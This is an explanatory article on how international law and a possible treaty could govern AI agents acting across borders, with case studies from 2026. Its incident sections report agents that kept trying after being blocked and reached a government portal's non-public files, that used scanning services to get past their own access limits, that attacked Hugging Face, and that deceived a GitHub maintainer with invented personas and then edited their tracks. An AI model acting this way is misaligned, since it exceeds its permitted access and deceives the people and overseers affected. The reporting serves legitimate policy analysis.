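# International treaties for AI agents and platforms that operate across borders

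## AI agents that act in other countries

An AI agent is an artificial intelligence system that pursues a task by taking actions, such as running code, using websites or making purchases, with little step-by-step human direction. An agent that a company runs in one country can act over the internet on a server in another within seconds, with no licence or local office there, but the laws that might restrain it are mostly national. An international treaty on AI agents would address this mismatch. It would have to settle which country's law applies to an agent's acts, who is responsible for damage, how a government can find out whose agent it is dealing with, and who has to warn whom when something goes wrong. As of December 2026, states have concluded no treaty specifically on agents, but they can now draw on a set of documented cases, most of them from mid-2026.

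### Agents, platforms and the parties behind them

A chatbot answers a person's question with text, and nothing else happens unless the person acts on it. An agent usually uses the same kind of language model, but a surrounding program connects the model's output to tools such as a web browser or a payment form. The model chooses a step, the program carries it out and feeds back the result, and the cycle repeats until the task is complete or somebody stops it.

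A simple chatbot asked what a country spends on prescriptions will give a figure from its training data, which may be right or wrong. An agent asked the same question may open the health ministry's website, download some tables, try another site if the first blocks it, and write a short program to add up the columns. No human approves each step, and the person who set the task may not know which countries' computers the agent will contact, because the agent chooses its sources as it works.

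Chatbots and agents differ in degree. Many products sold as chatbots now search the web, and some agents ask permission before they spend money. Governments have been slow to write rules around the distinction. A briefing text on Longterm Wiki contrasts "agentic" AI with older models that need human intervention. It cites a US Defense Department information centre as saying that it knew of no official policy specifically on agentic AI.

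A platform is an online service through which agents act or reach users, such as a marketplace, cloud host, app store or social network. An agent involves up to three parties. The developer builds the model or the agent, the operator runs it as a service, and the user gives it the task. These parties can be in different countries. A travel firm in Brazil might offer a booking agent built on a Californian developer's model, rent servers for it in Ireland, and sell the service to a customer in Portugal who wants a hotel in Japan. If the agent damages the hotel's reservation system, five countries have some connection to the damage. One company can also fill all three roles, as happened in the best documented case of 2026.

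### How states make a treaty

A treaty is a written agreement that creates legal duties for the states that join it. Delegates negotiate a text, often for years, and adopt it. Governments then sign it. For most treaties among many states, signing shows that a country intends to join and obliges it not to defeat the treaty's purpose in the meantime, but does not yet bind it to the terms. A state agrees to be bound by ratifying the treaty, which means formally accepting it, usually after its parliament has approved. The treaty commonly enters into force when a number of states fixed in the text have ratified it, and it then binds only those that have joined.

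A non-binding declaration requires little more than governments negotiating a text and publishing it. A state that later ignores it may face political consequences but breaks no legal duty. In human rights law, the United Nations General Assembly adopted the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which is not a treaty, in 1948. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights turned much of the same content into treaty law. It was adopted in 1966 and entered into force in 1976, 28 years after the declaration, once 35 states had ratified it.

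### The Medicare statistics portal in Australia

In June 2026, an AI agent belonging to OpenAI, the American company that makes ChatGPT, reached unpublished files on an Australian government website, the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service. Services Australia, which administers Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, uses the public site to publish aggregate figures on matters such as spending.

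Anthony Albanese, the Australian prime minister, made the incident public on 24 September, Australian time, while attending the United Nations General Assembly in New York. According to the Prime Minister of Australia's *Press conference* (2026), OpenAI's research team had set an internal model to research public spending on medicine online. The portal repeatedly blocked the agent's requests, but the agent tried alternatives, reached both public and non-public files, and wrote files to an internal server. OpenAI was the developer, operator and user, because it had built the model, was running the agent, and had its own staff set the task.

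Albanese dated the episode to 18 June. Some reports say 18 July, but the official record does not support that date. In November, the government tabled almost 100 pages of emails and text messages about the incident in parliament. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) draws a timeline from them that puts the breach at around four to five in the morning on 19 June in eastern Australia. It was then late morning on 18 June in San Francisco, where OpenAI has its headquarters, so the two June dates refer to the same event.

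OpenAI's notice to Services Australia gives the most specific description of what the agent reached. The company wrote that the model had read parts of the portal's program files and settings, listed files, and made a small test file on the server and read it back. OpenAI had found no sign that the model had seen patient records, personal information or credentials, deleted any data, or kept a way back in. According to Xinhua's *OpenAI breach of Australian healthcare system unacceptable* (2026), Richard Marles, who was acting prime minister during Albanese's trip, told reporters that the agent had reached aggregated medical statistics but no individual's medical data, and called the impact "relatively minor". Albanese was a little more cautious, saying the government believed "at this stage" that no personal information was involved and that a forensic investigation was continuing.

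Most of the anger in Canberra was about how OpenAI reported the incident. Information Age reports that OpenAI's security team had documented it internally by 12 August, after a retrospective review of billions of training and evaluation runs. That was about eight weeks after the incident, and OpenAI took another four weeks to tell Services Australia, the agency concerned. It emailed the agency at 2.42 am on 10 September, using an address kept for the public to report security flaws, and nobody noticed the message that day.

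There were further delays in Australia. Services Australia's security staff found the email almost 36 hours after it was sent, in a daily check of the inbox, and spent the start of the following week checking whether the flaw was real. They confirmed it on 15 September, and the agency reported it to the Australian Signals Directorate, the government's cyber intelligence agency. The prime minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard of it nine days after the email was sent.

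Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said that OpenAI had taken "way too long" to give notice, and that both the delay and the way it gave notice were unacceptable. He had told Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, the same in a call that day. The government set up a taskforce under the prime minister's department, referred the matter to a parliamentary committee on AI, and asked for urgent advice on whether anyone had committed an offence and whether to involve the federal police. A few days later OpenAI apologised and announced its own Australian task force, The Queenslander reported in *OpenAI apologises for Medicare hack, creates task force* (2026).

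The claim that the agent had "hacked" anything was disputed almost immediately. Alexander Martin (2026), in *Doubts grow over claims OpenAI agent hacked Australian Medicare portal*, reported that archived copies of the site's code directed visitors to a data source that required no login. If so, the agent may have gone where the site directed it. Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, thought it was unclear whether the event was a hack in the normal sense. Neither OpenAI nor the Australian government had released the agent's activity logs at that point.

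OpenAI's notice, which became public later, weakens this account but does not quite refute it. Reading program settings and creating a file on a server goes further than following a link to an unprotected table. But the notice is the company's own summary, and entering a poorly secured part of a site is different from breaking through its security. A treaty that forbade agents "unauthorised access" to foreign computers would have to specify which of these it meant.

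The taskforce's work ended in the *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, published by the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (PM&C). On 10 November the government released the review's 18 recommendations and accepted all of them, but withheld the findings, as Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026) noted. The findings are now available. The reviewers judged the timing and method of OpenAI's disclosure inadequate, but its cooperation since then constructive. They concluded that the government's procedures for cyber incidents work well against malicious attackers but were not designed to recognise an event like this one, and that officials were unsure for some time whether it was anything new. They considered the incident less important for its immediate effects than for what it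 revealed about Australia's preparedness.

Two of the recommendations concern the limits of a single country's power. The reviewers want the Australian government to consider compulsory, time-limited reporting of AI safety incidents, a subject on which states may also owe duties to one another. They also want the government to keep encouraging leading AI firms to set up research, training and safety work in Australia, to "maximise leverage" with those firms. The government would need this leverage less if it could already compel a company in California to answer its questions. It is also considering a criminal offence of failing to prevent AI safety incidents, and plans dedicated AI safety legislation for 2027.

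### Transluce's search through public scan records

That week, OpenAI's agents also targeted the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, a separate agency that publishes national health statistics. According to the Information Age timeline, the agent tried and failed to get non-public data from the institute before it turned to the Medicare portal on 19 June. Outside researchers found traces of agents targeting the institute on 20 and 21 June, after the Medicare breach. Either there were several attempts or one account has the order wrong, and the published evidence does not show which explanation is right. The attempts described in both accounts appear to have failed.

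Cable, Chiu and colleagues (2026), most of whom work at or with the nonprofit AI research lab Transluce, published *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net* on 23 September, as Albanese was speaking. They used public evidence rather than any company's logs. It came from urlquery, a security service that scans web addresses on request and keeps many of the results public. Agents had been using urlquery to get around limits on their own internet access, which left a record of their activity. The researchers collected about 30,000 scans from November 2025 to September 2026 that may have come from agents.

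The researchers' evidence is fairly strong from 6 March 2026 onward, beginning with an attempt to retrieve Thai drug-enforcement statistics in which each failure led to a more elaborate try. They are less sure that the same agents ran the November scans, which were cruder and included searches for old theme-park data. The latest activity they report is from 16 September, a week before they published.

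In this traffic, the researchers identified three attempted intrusions: on the University of New Mexico's digital library on 25 and 26 May, on the public statistics site Data USA on 28 May, and on the Australian institute in June. All three appear to have failed, as the agents made only a few tries and the researchers saw no evidence that any had worked. They caution that a success could have gone unseen, because urlquery also runs private scans and agents have other routes to the internet.

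Cable and colleagues link two of the three attempts, those on Data USA and the Australian institute, to a group of agents that OpenAI had already confirmed as its own. They base the link on shared targets, tactics and timing, and claim no such link for the attempt in New Mexico. They find it most striking that the agents, which had not been given a hacking exercise, tried to break in when ordinary requests for statistics failed. The researchers suggest that the agents may have learned to do this over successive rounds of training, but say that their evidence is consistent with the idea and does not prove it.

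A week later, the group published *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026), which described failed attempts on a civil rights database of the US Department of Education and on Library and Archives Canada. It also reported aggressive probing, short of hacking, of sites belonging to the White House, several federal departments, and agencies in five US states. The group did not find that an agent had obtained non-public information in any of these cases.

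The attempt on the US Education Department took place on 17 June, amid more than 200,000 requests to its website. Transluce informed the department on 25 September, and US and Canadian officials reported no sign of compromise, according to Bot Mutiny's *AI Agents Probed US Education Department and Canadian Archive Sites, Researchers Say* (2026). Transluce does not confidently attribute these attempts to OpenAI, although the tactics resemble those of OpenAI's agents. Some of the traffic passed through a feature of Arquivo.pt, a Portuguese web archive. Officials who checked only their own logs might therefore have seen requests from the Portuguese archive, with no indication of who had sent the agent or from where.

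Models from developers other than OpenAI also behave in this way. A volunteer's post of 14 October in Transluce's *Incident Investigations* describes models from the MiniMax, GLM and Grok families trying to get past registration and bot checks at the US Environmental Protection Agency during benchmark runs, which are standard tests of a model's ability. MiniMax and GLM come from Chinese companies. The post does not establish that any attempt succeeded or that the developers were running the models. Anyone can run a published benchmark, and they can do so on their own machines if the model's weights are downloadable. In another post from the same day, about agents searching historical newspapers, both the model and the operator are unknown.

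### Hugging Face

In July 2026, during an evaluation, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, an American company whose website lets developers around the world share AI models and datasets. It is the most serious incident OpenAI has disclosed. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, a page with entries for July, August and September, the company first treated the matter primarily as a security issue because the agents had compromised the platform itself and not just one account on it. It later concluded that the models had used misaligned strategies, meaning conduct their developers did not intend, to solve hard tasks. The main driver was a highly capable research model that OpenAI had never released.

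METR, a research institute that evaluates AI systems, independently reviewed the incident. It found that roughly 700 agents had attacked Hugging Face directly over six days, while earlier reports had mentioned only one or two, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board while trying to get past a common test of hacking skill.

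OpenAI and Hugging Face are both American companies, so the Hugging Face incident is not in itself a dispute between states. It is relevant here because of what OpenAI found when it reviewed its past runs. According to the company's account, relayed in Newsroom America's *OpenAI Says Misaligned Models Breached Third Parties, Notifies Dozens* (2026), OpenAI was notifying outside parties on a rolling basis, beginning with those whose security controls its models might have bypassed or whose services they had impaired. In less dramatic cases, agents had posted material on other people's websites, which the company calls "agent spam", and had sometimes sent training and evaluation data to outside services. TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026) reports that OpenAI had written to more than 100 organisations by 26 September.

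OpenAI decided the order and content of these notices. Its public summaries do not name the recipients, so they do not show how many are outside the United States or how many are governments. Services Australia was one recipient, and details of its case are public because the Australian government chose to discuss it and a senator asked for the correspondence.

### A test run by the British government

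The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests the most capable AI models for dangerous abilities. In July, one of its tests reached real people. AISI's *Incident Report* describes an exercise in which agents worked alone, over many steps, to solve a cybersecurity challenge on a simulated network. AISI ran the exercise 122 times with seven models. In 10 of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorized actions on the live internet. Mythos 5, made by the American company Anthropic and used in 43 runs, took 17 of these actions. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, used in 35 runs, took the other two, both in a single run.

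In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project on GitHub, an American platform where programmers store and review code. It posed as several invented people to press the project's maintainer to approve the change. When someone publicly challenged the proposal, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The human maintainer rejected the code. Agents also sent messages to real people to try to get them or their AI tools to run harmful code. One agent left public notes offering to cooperate with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and used those notes.

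AISI found that the behaviour caused no real-world harm, but acknowledged that in several cases only human alertness prevented it. The behaviour lasted from 25 to 28 July. On 28 July the institute's security monitoring flagged unusual traffic, and staff stopped all the runs within an hour. Before publishing, AISI informed GitHub, the GitHub users the agent had dealt with, and other affected parties. Its public account does not list any foreign government among those informed.

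Ten runs in 122 is about 8 per cent, but this should not be read as the rate at which agents misbehave. Most of the 19 actions belong to one sustained line of activity by one agent. AISI had deliberately given the agents open internet access and switched off the developers' misuse filters, so the conditions differed from those of public use. In some runs a faulty instruction also led the agent to believe that the task had no solution within its limits, although agents exceeded their limits in other runs without such an instruction. AISI also does not know to what extent the agent believed that the people it was deceiving were real. It saw no clear indication of similar conduct outside testing, and the cases at OpenAI also arose in research, training and evaluation. There is so far little evidence that agents in ordinary commercial use do such things.

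The roles that were combined in the Australian case were separate in this test. Anthropic and OpenAI were the developers, while AISI was both operator and user. This means an agency of the British state was running the agent that tried to deceive a volunteer programmer on an American platform. AISI had not asked for the deception, and its staff stopped it when they discovered it. The law of state responsibility governs whether a state is still responsible for such an act.

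### Agents that a government directs

In an older case, from September 2025, investigators detected an espionage campaign against roughly 30 targets around the world, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. They concluded that a Chinese state-sponsored group had chosen the targets itself and manipulated Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, into trying to break into them. The attackers succeeded in a small number of cases, according to Security Today's *AI Used as Part of Sophisticated Espionage Campaign* (2025).

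No official account of the 2026 incidents names a government that directed an agent against another country, and neither the Australian government nor AISI has reported large damage. OpenAI's researchers wanted figures on medical spending and had no evident use for the portal's program files. The harm in the Medicare case was therefore mild, but the case is difficult for treaty drafters. A ban on sending AI agents to attack other states would cover the espionage campaign, at least on paper, but not a company whose agent entered a foreign government's server while looking up statistics, without anyone intending it.

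## Territory, sovereignty and jurisdiction

A government that finds a foreign AI agent in its computers will probably first claim that its territory has been violated. The rules on territory bind every member of the United Nations, but states wrote them with armies in mind, and they are poorly suited to programs. Suppose an agent working for a property dealer gets into another country's online land register and replaces the owner's name on one plot. Nobody has crossed a border or disturbed the land, but the register now lists someone else as its owner.

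### What states may not do to each other

Territorial integrity is a state's right not to have its territory seized, divided or attacked by another state. Article 2(4) of the UN Charter protects this right by forbidding members to threaten or use force against any state's territorial integrity or political independence. A cyber operation can count as force, and governments generally judge this by its effects. The UK government's *Application of international law to states’ conduct in cyberspace* (2021) compares those effects with the effects of physical weapons. To identify an armed attack, which would justify self-defence, it considers death, injury and the destruction of property. If a state sent an AI agent to open the gates of a dam, the operation might meet that test. Editing a land register would not, because the same government would still control the land and a clerk could restore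 the owner's name.

The rule of non-intervention, which covers some conduct short of force, forbids a state from coercing another in matters that the other may decide freely, such as its political system or foreign policy. The International Court of Justice set out the test in 1986, in a case that Nicaragua brought against the United States over American support for armed rebels, and treated coercion as the essence of the wrong. The British statement's modern examples include altering an election result, undermining a financial system and targeting essential medical services. The property dealer's agent is not trying to make a government do anything, and even a foreign intelligence service that secretly copied the whole register would probably not be coercing anyone.

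Sovereignty is the broadest of these ideas. The usual definition, from the 1928 Island of Palmas arbitration, is independence, meaning the right to exercise a state's functions in a part of the globe to the exclusion of every other state (quoted by CCDCOE, a NATO-accredited cyber defence centre in Estonia). Hardly any government doubts that sovereignty applies online. Krishnamurthy, in *Anchoring Digital Sovereignty*, reviewed statements by some 30 governments and found only one that did not affirm this, possibly because of a poor translation. By July 2026 more than 100 states had published positions, alone or jointly, according to the *EU Statement* (2026) delivered at the UN by the EEAS, the EU's diplomatic service. These states disagree about whether sovereignty is itself a rule that a cyber operation can break, or only a principle from which narrower rules, such as non-intervention, derive.

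### The dispute over sovereignty as a rule

Britain is the clearest holdout against treating sovereignty as a binding rule in cyberspace. In its 2021 statement, it calls sovereignty fundamental but finds in it no specific prohibition on cyber conduct beyond non-intervention. Gary Corn and Robert Taylor, who both held senior legal posts in the US Defense Department, also call sovereignty a principle and not a binding rule. Schmitt and Vihul (2017), who argue for the rule, write in *Sovereignty in Cyberspace* that hesitant states seem to value their own freedom to operate in foreign networks above protection from others' operations. Although this explanation comes from opponents, it fits Corn and Taylor's worry that, under such a rule, a state wanting to disrupt terrorists' servers abroad would first need the host country's consent or the approval of the UN Security Council.

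Many more states have said that sovereignty is a rule. CCDCOE's *Sovereignty* collects such statements from Brazil, Canada, China, Czechia, Finland, France and Germany, among others. The Dutch government calls respect for other countries' sovereignty an obligation in its own right and cites the Nicaragua judgment in support. But these governments disagree about what breaks the rule.

For France, China and the African Union, unauthorised entry into a system can be enough to breach sovereignty, and the African Union expressly rejects any minimum level of harm. On this view, a state's agent that entered the land register to change it could breach sovereignty before altering any entry. Canada requires significant harmful effects. It would probably not count an operation that forces the victim to reinstall an operating system, and it does not count espionage. Czechia includes interference with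 data that a government needs for its functions, but only if the interference significantly disrupts them, as when ransomware delays pension payments. Changing one name on one plot would be unlikely to meet that test. New Zealand also said in a 2025 statement that not every unauthorised intrusion breaches territorial sovereignty, as summarised in CADE's *Three nations outline cyber law views ahead of UN talks*.

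Attempts to sort these states into political camps have only partly succeeded. *On the Politics and Ideologies of the Sovereignty Discourse in Cyberspace* places the United States and its partners in the Five Eyes intelligence alliance in one camp, China, Russia and Iran in an opposing camp, and states that treat sovereignty as a rule in a third. But Canada and New Zealand, both Five Eyes members, accept the rule, and China calls sovereignty legally binding in terms similar to France's. Governments disagree more sharply about how much harm an operation must cause to violate sovereignty than about whether to call sovereignty a rule. According to a UN transcript, Switzerland, speaking for 33 states in 2026, still described clarifying how the law applies in practice as central to the work of the UN's new forum on the subject.

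A larger difficulty in applying this law to AI agents is that an operation violates sovereignty only if the victim can attribute it to another state. CCDCOE notes that experts disagree on whether a private actor can violate sovereignty. Just Security's *Governing AI Agents Globally* says that international law prohibits states from using agents to undermine other states' sovereignty, a position most governments hold but Britain does not. It also acknowledges that an agent's acts are not directly attributable to a state. The company whose agent entered the Australian statistics portal was private, so the dispute over sovereignty may be irrelevant to such a case.

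### Powers and grounds of jurisdiction

Jurisdiction is a state's legal power over people and companies, and it matters more than sovereignty for agents that private firms run. It has three parts. The power to prescribe lets a state make rules for certain conduct, the power to adjudicate lets its courts judge a case, and the power to enforce lets its officials carry out a decision, for instance by seizing a server or arresting somebody. It is useful here to separate adjudication from enforcement, though some textbooks combine them, because a court can often give judgment against a company when local officials cannot enforce it.

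A state can claim jurisdiction over conduct that takes place at least partly on its territory. This includes acts that begin there and finish abroad, or begin abroad and finish there. A state can also claim jurisdiction on the basis of nationality, which allows it to regulate its own citizens and companies wherever they act. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) notes that Britain has been extending companies' criminal liability abroad, including for failures to prevent fraud and bribery, and predicts the same for offences that AI agents cause.

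Under the effects doctrine, a state claims jurisdiction over conduct that took place entirely abroad because it caused harm in the state's territory. This is the most contested ground for jurisdiction and the most important one for AI agents. Two narrower grounds are the protective principle, which covers foreign acts against a state's security or other vital interests, such as forging its passports, and the passive personality principle, which covers harm to its nationals abroad.

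All of these grounds support the making of rules. None allows a police officer to work in another country without its consent.

### Why rules reach further than enforcement

Two cases, more than seventy years apart, show how much the powers differ. In August 1926 the French steamer *Lotus* struck a Turkish coal ship on the high seas, killing eight Turkish nationals. When the *Lotus* reached Constantinople, Turkey prosecuted the French officer who had been on watch. France objected that only the state whose flag the ship flew could try him. In 1927 the Permanent Court of International Justice, the forerunner of the International Court of Justice, found for Turkey by its president's casting vote.

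The judges drew a distinction that lawyers still use. A state may not exercise its power in any form on another state's territory unless a rule permits it, but it has wide freedom to apply its own laws, in its own courts, to events abroad unless a rule forbids it. The collision had taken effect on a Turkish ship, which the court treated like Turkish territory. Later practice has given states less freedom to apply their laws to events abroad. According to the standard textbook, jurisdiction is now presumed to be territorial, and a state needs a specific basis to extend it further. The limit on exercising power in another state's territory still holds. Turkey could try the officer because he had sailed into a Turkish port. If he had stayed in France, Turkish law would have been the same, but Turkey could not have gone there to arrest him without permission.

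In 2000, two French associations sued Yahoo!, an American company, because people in France could view Nazi memorabilia on its American auction site, which French law forbids displaying. The Paris court held that the harm occurred in France. Experts told it that Yahoo! could recognise about 70 per cent of French visitors from their internet addresses, and in November the court ordered the company to block French visitors from viewing the items or face a fine of 100,000 francs a day.

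Yahoo! then asked a federal court in California to declare the order unenforceable in the United States, and the trial judge did so in 2001 on free speech grounds. An appeal court dismissed Yahoo!'s case in 2006 without settling whether American courts would have to enforce the order, and the French associations never collected the fines. Yahoo! had meanwhile banned most Nazi items from its auctions, but denied that the order was the reason. France had a rule and a judgment, but most of the company assets it could have seized were in the United States.

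A state with authority over the company is in a much stronger position, even when the evidence is abroad. In the *Microsoft Ireland* litigation, which Krishnamurthy recounts, American investigators demanded emails that Microsoft held on a server in Ireland. An appeal court ruled against them in 2016 because the statute did not cover data stored abroad. Congress changed the statute in 2018, so an American warrant can now compel an American provider to retrieve data from a foreign server, and investigators do not have to act abroad themselves.

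### One agent, five countries

The land register case could realistically span five countries. A company in country A builds the agent and runs it as a service. The property dealer, in country B, asks the agent for a clean list of the owners along a stretch of coast. The agent runs on a rented server in country C. It uses an online marketplace for software tools, run from country D, to find a connector that can write to land registers as well as read them. It then finds a name in country E's register that conflicts with the dealer's list, and wrongly changes it to match. The true owner loses a sale before anybody notices.

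| State | Connection | Grounds for applying its law | What it can enforce at home |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Developer and operator | Territory, because the company designed and ran the agent there; nationality of the company | Inspect or fine the company, order it to stop the agent, seize its assets |
| B | User | Territory, because the dealer gave the instruction there; nationality of the dealer | Question or prosecute the dealer, search the dealer's office |
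| C | Server | Territory, because the software ran there | Seize the server, order the hosting firm to keep its logs |
| D | Platform | Territory, because the agent obtained the tool there; nationality of the platform company | Order the platform to withdraw the tool or disclose account records |
| E | Harm | Territory, because the alteration took effect there; effects; harm to its national | Restore the record, block traffic, seize any assets the company has in E |

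All five states can claim jurisdiction based on territory alone. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) lists much the same candidates for which place's law an AI system should follow: where it operates, where its servers are, where its developer or deployer is, and where the affected people live. The paper does not choose among them, and general international law has no ranking of the grounds for jurisdiction.

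Most people would intuitively say that State E has the strongest claim, since its register and its citizen were harmed. But E is also the state that can do the least. It can correct the record, but it needs A's help to question an engineer or read the agent's logs, and A may have little reason to give it. If A punishes only deliberate intrusion, and nobody intended this one, the conduct may not be a crime there. Many extradition treaties would then not help E, because they require the conduct to be a crime in both countries. The owner's claim for the lost sale raises separate questions about which courts can hear it and which law applies.

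State C illustrates a different mismatch. It has the power to shut down the server, but its connection to the events is almost accidental. The operator might have rented the server there because it was cheap that day, and might restart the agent elsewhere within hours.

Small changes to the facts would affect enforcement. If the company in A has a subsidiary and paying customers in E, then E can fine it and expect the fine to have an effect. Peter Swire, an American law professor, calls such companies elephants, because they are too large to hide from the authorities where they do business. He contrasts them with mice, small operators who multiply quickly and disappear. If the dealer had instead downloaded a model and run it on a machine in B, the developer in A could not stop the agent, and enforcement would depend on whether B chose to pursue a small operator like the dealer.

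When several states act, their demands may accumulate or conflict. Watney's *Digital Sovereignty and Cross-Border Compliance in Internet Governance* gives an example from January 2026, when Grok, the AI tool built into the social network X, was reported to have generated sexualised deepfakes. Britain's communications regulator opened an investigation, and California opened its own within days. The European Commission had fined X €120 million the month before for other failings. An American company that satisfies one authority may also face action from another. In August 2025, the US Federal Trade Commission warned American firms that weakening encryption or censoring content at a foreign government's demand could break American consumer law.

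### The reach of the EU AI Act

The European Union has gone further than most in stating by statute how far its law reaches. Article 2 of its AI Act covers providers who put an AI system on the EU market, wherever they are, and deployers in the Union, meaning those who use a system under their own authority. It also covers providers and deployers elsewhere if the system's output "is used in the Union". With this last rule, the drafters had in mind a European firm that hires a contractor abroad to run a system and send back the results.

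AI agents fall within the EU AI Act. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) finds that an agent meets every element of the Act's definition of an AI system, although the Act never mentions agents. *AI Agents*, by the American law firm Steptoe, reports that the European Commission also does not regard agents as a separate category.

Whether the Act covers the agent in the land register is much less clear. If country E is in the Union and the other four are outside it, the answer depends on whether the agent's output was used in the Union. The Act's definition of an AI system includes outputs that influence "physical or virtual environments", and a changed entry on which a European registrar then relies seems to be such an output. On the other hand, nobody in the Union asked for the change. The dealer wanted a list to use in B, and the Act's preamble refers to output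 that is *intended* for use in the Union. A court could go either way, though the second reading is closer to the legislators' worry that firms would escape the Act by moving a computer abroad.

If country B is in the Union instead, scope is easy to settle, because the dealer is a deployer there and receives the list there. California takes a similar approach. *Global AI Governance Overview* (2025) explains that the state's AI statutes depend on where the user is, not where the company is registered. That test is simple to apply, but it leaves out the person whose record a stranger's agent has altered.

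The Act's heavier duties apply only to uses it classes as high-risk, such as recruitment or credit scoring, so an agent that compiles lists of landowners may have few obligations even if the Act covers it. Foreign providers of high-risk systems must appoint a representative in the Union, which gives regulators someone to contact. Regulators' strongest leverage is still access to the European market. A company that wants European customers will usually obey, but one that has none can resist a European fine much as Yahoo! resisted the French one.

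Agents that choose their tools while running can also send data to a country that no employee chose. For example, a European recruitment firm's agent might check applicants' diplomas through a service in Germany. If that service goes down, the agent might find another in a country with no comparable privacy law and send the applicants' papers there. Some writers on European law use the term "agentic tool sovereignty" for the question of whether a state, or a firm answerable under its law, can keep control over which foreign services an agent picks up as it works. The AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to have written agreements with most suppliers of its tools, but the provider cannot sign one in advance with a supplier that the agent has yet to discover.

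Carefully built systems may be able to avoid this problem. Bristows' *Spotlight on agentic AI*, a law firm's commentary on the work of Nannini and colleagues, classes the selection of tools from a documented catalogue as adaptive behaviour that a provider can anticipate. If the provider anticipated Tuesday's switch in the original assessment, it need not count as a "substantial modification", which would require a new assessment. A provider could therefore list the approved services and their countries and have the surrounding program block all others, though this would make the agent less useful. For agents that search freely, Nannini and colleagues conclude that a high-risk system whose behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace cannot currently meet the Act's essential requirements.

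Official guidance and technical standards have been slow to arrive. Nannini and colleagues found no guidance on agents from the EU's AI Office as of early 2026, and Tech Policy Press' *The EU AI Act Is Not Ready for Agents* noted that the technical standards for high-risk systems had been delayed to late 2026. Warthon (2026), in *AI Agents Across the Atlantic*, concludes that neither EU nor American law offers a complete framework.

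Listing suppliers in a catalogue also does not change who can give them orders. An American cloud company must obey American orders whatever its contract with a European customer says. Consensus Drift's *The Kill Switch and the Long Arm* describes an EU proposal based on this reasoning. The proposed Cloud and AI Development Act would sort services into four levels, from those that run on machines in Europe to those free of foreign control throughout their supply chain, and public agencies would have to use the higher levels for sensitive work. In effect, the EU would be trying to bring enforcement power within its own territory by changing who owns the supplier.

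### Borrowing from the law of the sea

Krishnamurthy, a law professor at the University of Colorado, thinks the trouble starts with treating the online world as territory. His proposal is about the internet in general, not AI agents, but it is the most developed alternative to the territorial approach and bears directly on software that accesses computers in other countries.

Krishnamurthy first argues that the location of cables and servers does not settle which law must govern what people do through them. Dapo Akande and other international lawyers hold that "cyberspace" is only equipment and people, all of which have a physical location. Krishnamurthy answers that ships are also made from materials found on land, and nearly every voyage begins and ends in a port, yet the sea has its own law. This shows that states *may* treat the internet as a separate domain. It gives weaker support to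 the claim that they should, because a ship on the high seas is outside every country, whereas the land register never leaves country E.

Krishnamurthy's next premise is that territorial sovereignty gives states too much power. They may legally shut foreigners out of any computer on their soil, even if the visit is harmless, and human rights law rarely helps because it mostly obliges states to protect people under their own control. About 70 states have made a non-binding pledge to keep the internet open and global. Krishnamurthy admits that a legal ban on harmless foreign visitors may seem fanciful, but replies that access this valuable should not depend on governments' goodwill. The premise is more persuasive for a Canadian reading an Indian newspaper than for AI agents, because a ministry whose website receives thousands of automated requests an hour has a decent reason to turn some visitors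 away before it knows whether they are harmless.

The law of the sea is a model of limited authority. A coastal state has sovereignty over the first twelve nautical miles from its coast, but must allow foreign ships innocent passage, meaning passage that does not harm the state's peace, good order or security. From there to 200 miles, it controls fishing and other resources, while most other authority over a ship belongs to the state whose flag the ship flies. Two states can also have different rights in the same place. In parts of the Bay of Bengal, Bangladesh has rights over the seabed while India or Myanmar has rights over the water above it.

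Krishnamurthy finally applies this gradation to the internet. Defence networks and power grids would count as a state's "internal" waters, from which it could exclude everyone. Access to an ordinary website would resemble innocent passage. Traffic that merely crosses a country between two foreign points would be freer still. He would also divide authority by technical layer, giving states full sovereignty over the physical cables but much weaker rights over the transport of data between devices. Christopher Yoo, an American scholar of internet law, has warned against writing any particular network design into law, since designs change. Krishnamurthy responds that some form of layering will survive and that the law need only follow its broad outline.

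Innocent passage depends on conduct, which would help in applying it to the agents of 2026. An agent that reads a public page and leaves would be in innocent passage, and one that starts probing a server after a refusal would lose that protection. But the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea lists "research or survey activities" among those that make a ship's passage non-innocent, and many agents are meant to gather data. Ships also fly flags, which let a coastal state identify the government responsible, and agents so far have nothing equivalent.

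Graded access also does not settle who may try the case afterwards, the question that divides A from E. In the law of the sea, states disliked the *Lotus* judgment enough to reverse its result by treaty. Under the convention, only the ship's flag state or the accused person's own state may prosecute after a collision on the high seas. E would not like a treaty on agents that copied this rule, because the developer's or the user's government would get the case and the land register's owner would have to wait for foreign prosecutors to act.

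### What a jurisdiction clause would have to decide

The fate of *Lotus* does show that states can redistribute jurisdiction by agreement when the general rules do not suit them. A treaty on agents would need a clause that does so openly. In plain language, and with the disputed points still visible, it might read:

1. Each party shall apply its law to developers and operators established in its territory, wherever their agents act.
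2. A party may also apply its law to an agent's act that does substantial harm in its territory.
3. No party may enforce its law in another's territory without consent. On request, each party shall have logs preserved, agents stopped and evidence handed over within a fixed time.
4. Parties that claim the same case shall consult. If they cannot agree, the state that suffered the greatest harm shall have priority.

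The first paragraph turns a power into a duty, because A's failure to act is the main gap in the five-country case. The drafters would have to define "established". If registration alone is enough, companies may register wherever supervision is weakest. A test based on where the people who control the agent work would be harder to evade, but also harder to apply.

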